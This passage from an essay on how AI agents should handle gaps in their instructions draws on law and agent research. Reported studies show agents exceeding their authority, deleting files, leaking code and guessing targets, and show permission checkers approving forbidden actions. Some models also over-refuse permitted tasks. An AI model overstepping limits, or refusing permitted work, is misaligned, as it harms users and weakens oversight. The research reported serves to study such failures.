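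Both reasons apply to the office agent, because it uses the manager's login to act on the company's property and the company gave it that access for a purpose. A citizen's freedom is valuable to the citizen, who may delete family photographs on a whim and owes nobody an explanation. The office benefits from the agent's work but gains nothing from letting it act on a whim.

The agent's inability to pay damages supports the same conclusion. A citizen who takes a chance where no rule applies bears at least some of the loss if it goes wrong. When an agent does so, the loss falls on its user, its developer or a stranger. Similarly, employers usually pay for the mistakes that officials and employees make at work, and partly for that reason they limit what their staff may do.

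Defenders of default-allow can reply that the person behind the agent is often a private citizen. Someone who is free to reorganise their own photographs however they like can pass that freedom on by telling an agent to do as it sees fit. This is a good argument, but it relies on the owner's express permission, so the agent is no longer in a situation its instructions don't cover. People also can't pass on a freedom they don't have. A manager may let an agent experiment in the manager's own downloads folder, but can't authorise it to delete the payroll department's records.

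Treating the agent as an official wouldn't require listing every step it may take. Elias's exception for incidental steps would let an agent with permission to archive old reports create a folder for them, although no instruction mentions one. Deleting the .lgx files to make room for the archive would be much harder to call incidental.

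## The case for filling gaps by judgement

Nobody can list every step that is incidental to archiving old reports, so an agent allowed to take incidental steps has to judge which steps qualify. Some lawyers and AI researchers think an agent should fill most gaps by judgement in the same way. They object that both closure rules, default-deny and default-allow, settle a case simply because no rule mentions it, even when the reasons behind the existing rules clearly apply.

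Suppose the office agent finds a folder called "Bonuses 2026". The manager's instructions protect the payroll folder but don't mention this one. Default-allow would let the agent rearrange it. Default-deny would protect it, but would also stop the agent from correcting a spelling mistake in another folder's name. An agent that understood why the manager protected the payroll folder would leave the bonuses folder alone and fix the spelling.

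### How courts fill gaps

A court has to decide a case even when no law covers it. Under the first article of the Swiss Confederation's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a court applies the Code to every question that its wording or interpretation covers. The French text in the bilingual *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* (1907) refers to the letter or spirit of the law, so a judge has to consider what the existing provisions are for before declaring a gap. If no provision applies, the court follows customary law. If there is no custom either, it decides "in accordance with the rule that it would make as legislator", guided by established doctrine and case law.

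That last step requires a rule that covers more than the case at hand. Deleting the forty .lgx files may look sensible if the agent considers only those files and the shrinking disk space, but a rule of deleting every unidentified file on the drive that nobody has opened since 2023 looks much worse, because it could also destroy scanned deeds and the only copies of old contracts. An agent that reasoned like a Swiss judge would probably choose a narrower rule, such as deleting an unidentified file only if somebody could restore it.

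Judges also work under controls that an agent may lack. They give reasons, higher courts can overturn their rulings, and later judges usually follow the rulings that stand. If a company runs 200 agents and each makes its own rule for odd files, some will delete what others keep. A shared record of decisions would help, as long as a person reviews it before other agents follow one agent's mistake.

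Judges often fill a gap by analogy. They find a case that a rule covers, work out the reason for the rule, and apply the rule to the new case if the same reason holds. Choosing the comparison is the hard part. The .lgx files resemble temporary files, because a program may have written them and nobody opens them, but they also resemble old reports, because they may be the only record of something. The manager lets the agent delete temporary files but only archive old reports, so the comparison determines what the agent may do. The reason for each rule helps the agent choose between them. Temporary files are safe to delete because the program that wrote them can do without them or produce them again, and the agent doesn't know whether that is true of .lgx files.

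Criminal courts generally may not use analogy against the accused. In 1899, Germany's highest court held that tapping someone's electricity was not theft, because the criminal code defined theft as taking a thing and electricity was not a thing. The legislature created a new offence the following year. In 1935, the Nazi government let judges punish acts that merely resembled crimes, and the Allies repealed that power after the war.

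The ban protects people from a power that judges could otherwise extend. In the office, the staff need protection from the agent's power. A comparable limit would let the agent extend a prohibition by analogy, such as from the payroll folder to the bonuses, but would not let it extend a permission to destroy things. The agent would then leave the .lgx files in place, as default-deny requires, but could still correct a folder name.

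### Gaps in contracts

Contracts have gaps too, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong with a deal. Courts often fill them with the term that most people in the same position would have agreed to. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes instead choose a term that at least one side would dislike. Such a term, which they called a penalty default, gives people a reason to state what they want in advance.

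They used it to explain an oddity in American sales law. A court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. The buyer and seller can write down a quantity in seconds, while a court would struggle to work out how much they had meant to trade.

By the same reasoning, the agent can fill only some of the gaps in the manager's instructions well. It can name an archive folder about as well as the manager could. But the manager may be able to find out in a minute what .lgx files are, while the agent may never discover it from the drive. If the agent leaves the files in place, they keep taking up space, which gives the manager a reason to explain what they are. Leaving them therefore works as a penalty default. The economics of contracts thus supports judgement for some gaps and something close to default-deny for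 others.

### Implied authority and a load of tomatoes

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), comes closest to the position of an AI agent. *Actual Authority*, teaching material from Open Casebook, quotes the basic test from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. An agent has authority to act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to.

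That authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook illustrates the limits with a mechanic who has agreed to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to authorise the use of a half-inch socket or say which way to turn it, but the request doesn't authorise the mechanic to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology.

Under the *Restatement*, an agent should also interpret an instruction as it knows the principal means it or, if it doesn't know, as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. So an agent that knows the manager uses "temporary" only for files ending in .tmp can't use the dictionary definition to justify deleting other files. Trans-Lex's *agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on international commercial law, adds that authority extends to whatever is reasonably necessary for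 the principal's purposes, unless there are clear signs that the principal meant to grant less.

Under the 1958 edition of the *Restatement*, if the instructions don't provide for what has happened and the agent can't practicably reach the principal, the agent may do what it reasonably believes is necessary to prevent a substantial loss. English courts have applied similar conditions, as in *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921). The railway company had agreed to carry tomatoes from Jersey to the Covent Garden market in London. Bad weather delayed the ship, and a strike then delayed the unloading at Weymouth. Some of the tomatoes had gone bad, so the company's local agent sold the load there without contacting the owner.

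The contract was to carry the tomatoes, and selling someone's goods isn't incidental to carrying them, so the company needed the wider authority that the law grants in an emergency. It had a good argument that waiting would do harm, since tomatoes rot. But the Court of Appeal held it liable because it could have contacted the owner once the ship reached Weymouth and didn't. The owner was entitled to decide whether to sell, even if selling was the best option.

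In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), the agents lost even though they couldn't contact their principal. London fur dealers had bought furs for a merchant in Bucharest, and they sold them after the German occupation of Romania in the First World War cut off contact. The judge found that the sale was unnecessary, because furs keep well in storage, and that the dealers hadn't acted in good faith.

The .lgx files are more like the furs than the tomatoes. They lose nothing by waiting, and the manager is probably down the corridor. If the disk were going to fill up overnight and block incoming orders, agency law might let the agent move some files to another disk, but the agent would rarely need to delete them. So agency law gives an agent more freedom than a strict allowlist does, but permits drastic steps only in narrow circumstances.

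Agency law can leave so much to judgement partly because someone is held responsible for the result. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains that the law lets principals act through agents but ensures that they don't escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. A human agent who exceeds their authority may also have to pay damages, which an AI agent can't do.

### Extending a purpose to new cases

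Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compare a robot's reward function to an incomplete contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human employee would walk around it, even if the contract mentioned only boxes. The employee knows that breaking the vase would annoy the employer and that a court might read a duty to avoid damage into the contract.

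Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers can't rely on writing a complete reward function and need to build agents that can learn and apply the norms people use to fill gaps in contracts. Such an agent would treat the instruction to tidy the drive as including many things the manager never said.

This is difficult because a concept often depends on several features that always occurred together in the past but may not occur together in a new situation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in 2020 and called it model splintering. The agent's concept of a temporary file might splinter in this way.

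| Feature | Temporary files the agent knows | The .lgx files |
|---|---|---|
| A program wrote it | Yes | Probably |
| Nobody has opened it lately | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody would miss it | Yes | Unknown |

When features occur together in training, an agent can learn any one of them and behave perfectly. Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which the goal was to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played competently but often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned the wrong goal.

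Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation. The agent notices that the features no longer occur together, works out the different ways of extending the concept, and chooses between them according to what people value. If the choice is still unclear, the agent can act conservatively or ask for more information. In the game, the possible extensions would include "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". For the .lgx files, they would include "delete what nobody opens" and "delete what nobody would miss". The manager's reason for the rule favours the second version, but the agent can't apply that version until it knows what the files are for.

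In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about how agents extend what they have learned. The paper criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar on whether agents would resist being switched off. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. It therefore treats two functions that agree on every training situation as equally likely, no matter how differently they rank the options in a new situation.

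Thorstad illustrates the assumption with an unattended pet albino snake. A person who has never seen one still knows to walk away rather than steal it. Under the assumption, every reward function that favours walking away has an equally likely counterpart that favours theft, so an artificial agent would walk away at most half the time. If it could also kill the snake or use it to scare children, it would walk away at most a quarter of the time. Thorstad thinks this is absurd. Modern models learn what snakes and theft are, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

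This is a good objection to forbidding an action merely because the agent has never seen a similar scene. An albino snake looks new, but the reason not to take it is the same as for any other pet. Thorstad accepts that models don't always behave well outside their training data, and the coin game is one example. The .lgx files present a different difficulty, because the agent is told that the snake is a pet, and so belongs to someone, but can't tell from the drive whether anyone needs the files. Even an agent with excellent values could get that wrong.

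### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies now rely on judgement for cases their guidance doesn't cover. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains its reasons so that Claude can apply them to situations nobody anticipated. Where the constitution is unclear or incomplete, Claude should interpret it in the way that makes it most coherent, based on its wording, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties, apply whatever the argument for an exception.

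The constitution doesn't treat all gaps alike. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting for a person, such as by making its choices easy to reverse. It should take special care before a destructive action, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

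Anthropic's approach to gaps resembles that of a judge who interprets a statute as a coherent whole, while OpenAI's resembles agency law, which begins with what the principal wants. Both texts would probably lead a model to leave the .lgx files alone, since deletion is destructive and the manager's wishes are unknown, but neither guarantees it.

### How well agents judge what they may do

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within the authority that a user's request gives them. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority, and developed 286 tasks from them. In one example, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

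The researchers ran each task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. Nothing blocked the forbidden action, and the agent could always complete the task without it. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework.

Agents may overstep in fewer than a fifth of everyday jobs, because every task in the study puts some pressure on the agent, such as a tempting shortcut or an urgent item next to the one it should handle, and 118 of the tasks contain a malicious message. On the other hand, the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to violations in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious messages. Protecting an agent against attackers therefore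 isn't enough to keep it within its authority.

It is sometimes debatable whether an agent crossed the boundary. One user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this went too far, but the language model that scored the runs did not mark it as a violation. Their verdicts matched on 97 of the 100 runs that both scored, so such differences can't explain most of the violations.

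Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of gap cause the most trouble in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, and worded the request for each task in 32 ways. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action and identified the target, and in whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared one that other people relied on. Five combinations of model and framework attempted every version without a person approving their actions.

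The table covers only the runs in which agents acted rather than stopping or asking. In 55.8% to 67.8% of those runs, depending on the combination, they affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary.

| Wording of the request | Right action, nothing more | Acted on a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Target left vague | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Action stated clearly | 50.9% | 31.9% |
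| Action left vague | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Mistake would stay contained | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Mistake would affect a shared system | 43.0% | 37.6% |

Agents coped much better with a vague description of the action than with a vague target. They can often work out from context what the user wants to achieve, but if the user refers to "the old one" and there are four old ones, context may not show which one the user means. The agent faces a similar problem with the manager's .lgx files.

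The last two rows count more strongly against judgement. By the earlier calculation, the larger the possible harm, the lower its probability should have to be before an agent acts. Yet the agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Zhang and colleagues found something similar with newer models. In 91 matched pairs, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when doing so caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

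Qu and colleagues provide evidence that agents rely more on written boundaries than on their own sense of where the boundaries are. Removing the statement of what the user had consented to raised MiniMax-M2.7's violation rate from 3.9% to 21.1% and Sonnet 4.6's from 3.9% to 15.8%, similar to its effect on GLM-4.6. The average violation rate was 10.8% across their main set of 500 scenarios, which varied in how clear the boundary was. That figure may be somewhat high. When a person checked 50 runs, the automatic scoring had caught every violation, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged weren't violations.

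*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rates, from tests of nine models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It defines "blind goal-directedness" as pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Across 90 tasks, models showed this tendency in their reasoning or actions 80.8% of the time and fully carried out the unwanted action 41.3% of the time.

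Only 30 of the tasks were designed around missing or ambiguous information, and on those the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a directory, which contains two scripts. Agents often choose one by its name and run it without reading it, and it deletes every file. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced such behaviour, so the rates show that models can fail this way but not how often they do in ordinary use.

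### Whether better models would close the gap

Defenders of judgement can reply that these are failures of particular models, and that better models will make fewer mistakes. Shayegani and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, Ji and colleagues tested mostly small ones, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available by late 2026.

Some evidence supports this reply. When Shayegani and colleagues instructed the agent to pause and reflect on the context before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind goal-directedness across all 90 tasks fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. These models were evidently capable of better judgement than they showed by default.

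Reflection doesn't always change what an agent does, though. In one task, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. When instructed to consider safety and context, the model o4-mini noted that this was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but still applied the insecure one.

Zhang and colleagues found that extra reasoning made almost no difference overall, with violations in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. An agent that thinks longer may find more reasons for caution, or more ways to justify an extra step.

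Skill at finishing tasks doesn't predict restraint. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 15.4% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 23.7%. Across all 24 combinations, completion and violation rates were uncorrelated. Developers therefore can't assume that more capable models will have better judgement, but the difference between these two suggests that training can improve it.

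An agent with a low average violation rate may still be unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination, 24.3% of agent-task pairs produced at least one violation. Given the same request and the same files, an agent may respect the boundary in one run and cross it in the next. A court that decides a case badly at least has to give reasons that can be challenged on appeal.

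### Whether clearer limits would close it

Another reply is that the agents lacked information rather than judgement. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which are separate language models that approve or block an agent's actions in place of the user.

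The researchers ran 128 maintenance tasks in each product, along with tests of malicious instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete outdated files for a range of support tickets. Under the test's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Across the three products, agents proposed 143 actions outside the user's intended limits, and the checkers approved 54% to 93% of them.

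Stronger checkers didn't solve the problem. Codex's usual checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions on a repeat test, and a stronger model from the same company missed 82. Qwen Code's misses rose from 25 to 26 out of 35 with a stronger checker. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. That model also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

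Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A new employee given the same request might have made some of the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues then added the user's limits to each request. For example, one limit might say that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a named person and a named project. The checkers then judged the same actions again.

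| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file that it wasn't allowed to change.

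The researchers needed only eight statements for all 128 tasks. The statements gave general conditions without listing individual files or services, and the agents applied those conditions to objects that the statements never mentioned. An advocate of default-deny could say that this result supports rules, because the statements turned gaps into cases that the instructions covered. But applying general conditions in this way is close to what the defenders of judgement recommend, with the limits written down instead of left for the agent to guess.

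Someone still has to know which conditions to write. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, so the statements were complete by design, and they didn't test partial or mistaken ones. A manager who has never heard of .lgx files has no answer key to work from. But a condition can cover cases its author didn't foresee. For example, a ban on destroying anything the agent can't restore would cover the .lgx files.

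The agent would then need the facts to apply it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a command to cancel a job often contained only the job's number, while the owner's name appeared in earlier output. Checkers running on a range of models were told the limits. They approved 60% of forbidden cancellations when they couldn't read that output and 4% when they could.

The agent would also have to treat the limit as binding even when the loss looked small. In one test, Codex's checker rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it described the action as reversible, limited in scope or small. It let these actions through because little seemed likely to go wrong, even though it had judged that the user hadn't authorised them.

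## The case for asking for help

Many of the mistakes in the previous section happened because agents guessed at limits that the user could have explained in a sentence. Defenders of asking conclude that an agent should ask when it finds a gap, rather than apply a closure rule or rely on its own judgement. The earlier calculation supports them, since asking was the best choice for the .lgx files at almost any level of risk when the mentor was reliable and easy to consult. Their case therefore depends on how many questions an agent has to ask and how well people answer them.

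### How many questions an agent needs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole series safely. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own, so if the mentor would succeed 99% of the time and the agent 95%, the regret is 0.04. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

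Plaut and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general for both the agent's regret and the share of situations in which it asks for help to approach zero as T grows. If the share approaches zero, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides situations into sections so that an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in any other. In each section, one action is safe and the other has a tiny risk of catastrophe. Suppose a million situations are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent can only guess in those, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Even if that action causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 tries, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance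 of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern that the agent could learn. The result reverses if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to predict. Suppose the manager deletes unidentified files that nobody has opened for a certain number of years. If the manager deletes a file unopened for six years and keeps one unopened for four, the agent needs to ask only about files in between. For some families, the proof also requires some randomness in which situations arise, because an adversary who picked each one exactly could keep choosing situations where the agent can't yet predict the mentor's decision.

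Plaut and colleagues' agent works as follows:

- It gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following, and lowers the weights of those that conflict with the mentor's answers.
- It sometimes asks at random, to keep the weights accurate.
- Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up the action that policy recommends.
- If the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks.

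The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity test limits the damage from each one. The test relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

added risk from copying an old answer ≤ L × distance between the two situations.

If the constant L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.01, copying the old answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) defend this assumption with a medical example. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they say, the two spots wouldn't be similar, and a good measure of distance would place them far apart. This preserves the assumption but makes distance harder to measure. For example, an .lgx file may match a temporary file in size, age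 and folder, and differ only in that somebody needs it.

### When mistakes can't be undone

The first set of theorems is only about avoiding catastrophe. In the 2025 paper, the agent also has to do its job well in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can only guess which is which unless it has a mentor to ask.

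Plaut and colleagues prove that with a learnable mentor and local generalisation, the agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero, even though nobody ever resets the environment. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and then acts independently, so an agent that wipes the shared drive in its first week falls further behind every week. The proof links this to the earlier result by showing that if an algorithm is guaranteed to add no more than R to the total risk of catastrophe over T steps, its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1) × R. With T = 1,000 and R = 1%, the shortfall is at most about ten steps' worth of the highest possible reward.

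The number of questions may still be enormous. It grows in proportion to

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that meets a million situations would ask about 3% of the time with one dimension and 53% of the time with ten. To bring the share down to 1% with ten dimensions, it would need to meet 10^44 situations. These are upper limits, and an agent that started with a record of past decisions could ask less. But Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure distances perfectly.

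The agent also does only about as well as its mentor. Golden Handcuffs has to weigh every computable world to decide when to hand over to a mentor, while this agent needs only a measure of distance and a known family of policies. Both depend on good mentors. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent there.

### When nobody can answer

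A mentor may be asleep or in charge of too many agents. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and its rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

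They prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first situation it meets can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. They also prove that caution has limits. If every situation is far from any familiar one, the agent can't safely learn where acting would help, because abstaining doesn't show what acting would have done.

The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situations and divides it into small cells. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it acts in each cell until it learns from the results that acting there does harm, and then abstains in that cell for good. In effect, the agent follows default-allow inside the region and default-deny outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of situations the agent will meet, so it only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, when that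 number rises from a thousand to a million. The average regret approaches zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution.

That guarantee also assumes that abstaining is safe, which isn't true of a robotaxi that stops in traffic. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a mistake in their model is irreparable only relative to the length of the job, since enough later successes can outweigh any loss. But an office that has lost its only copy of a contract may never make up for the loss, however many later tasks succeed.

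Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether language-model agents can abstain sensibly. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note that contains two addresses. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the agent it could quit and another that told it when it must, such as when it needed more information to act safely. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

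Permitting agents to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.007. Instructing them to quit in specified situations raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In the Bitcoin task, an agent that was only permitted to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address. When instructed to quit in specified situations, it stopped and asked which address to use. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the instruction to quit.

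| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

Quitting reduced helpfulness only slightly, partly because the agents hadn't been very helpful to begin with, so they mostly gave up tasks they would have done badly. Every task was also ambiguous by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the instruction would reduce helpfulness on clear requests. That reduction can be large. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's similar prompt made GPT-4o stall on nearly every permitted task.

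### Pauses that name what is missing

Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism, because an agent could often ask a question and carry on. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose informed abstention, in which the agent pauses before a particular action and states what it lacks. It may lack details, as when a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. It may also lack confirmation that an earlier step worked, or authority for an action with large or binding effects.

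The agent has the .lgx filenames, which are all the delete command requires, but it lacks the authority to delete the files. It should therefore prepare the deletion, tell the manager which files it would delete, and wait for approval. The company decides in advance which tools need this approval, so the pause doesn't depend on a novelty detector. But somebody has to set the requirements for every tool, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider manageable for a fixed set of payroll operations and much harder for hundreds of varied tools.

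They blame a "compliance bias" in how developers train and test agents. In one benchmark, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found that a web agent that leaks a user's credit card details scores zero, the same as an agent that declines to act.

Their results suggest that a bias towards action is only part of the problem. Without any safety instruction, Llama 3.1 8B completed 91.7% of the permitted tasks but stopped on only 50.8% of the hazardous ones, as such a bias would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 often paused when it didn't need to, completing just 29.2% of the permitted tasks, yet it still failed to stop on 38.3% of the hazardous ones.

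### When people stop reading the questions

Asking for approval protects nobody if the person asked approves without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

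Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But many users had also chosen settings that reduced the number of prompts. Nearly half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and most of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

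Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed.

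Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because most testers missed the command even when fresh.

The earlier calculation assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the reviewer stops a share v of the harmful deletions and approves all the harmless ones. The average loss from asking is then c + p(1 − v)H, and asking is better than refusing when this is less than (1 − p)B. The table uses the same values as before (B = 1, H = 99, c = 0.1) and assumes that the automated check takes none of the manager's time.

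| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Better than refusing if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1.00% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.95% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 1.04% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 1.08% |
| Automated check | 89% | 8.4% |
| Perfect mentor | 100% | 90% |

For a manager as inattentive as these testers, asking is almost the same as default-allow. After 50 prompts, asking is slightly worse, because each question takes time and stops very little. Fatigue also undermines the theorems, which assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed however many questions the agent asks. If a tired manager approves one bad deletion, the agent may copy that answer in similar situations without asking again.

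The testers may have been less careful than people at work, since they had nothing to lose from a destructive command in a test environment. Anthropic also sells the product whose automated check performed better. Its other evidence also favors the automated check but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users generally choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

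On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. The check treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. The user must approve actions manually only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

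In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The miss rate was much higher in Yang and colleagues' tests, where nobody had stated the user's limits. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

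### Rules that postpone the question

Users could reduce the number of prompts by making some decisions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

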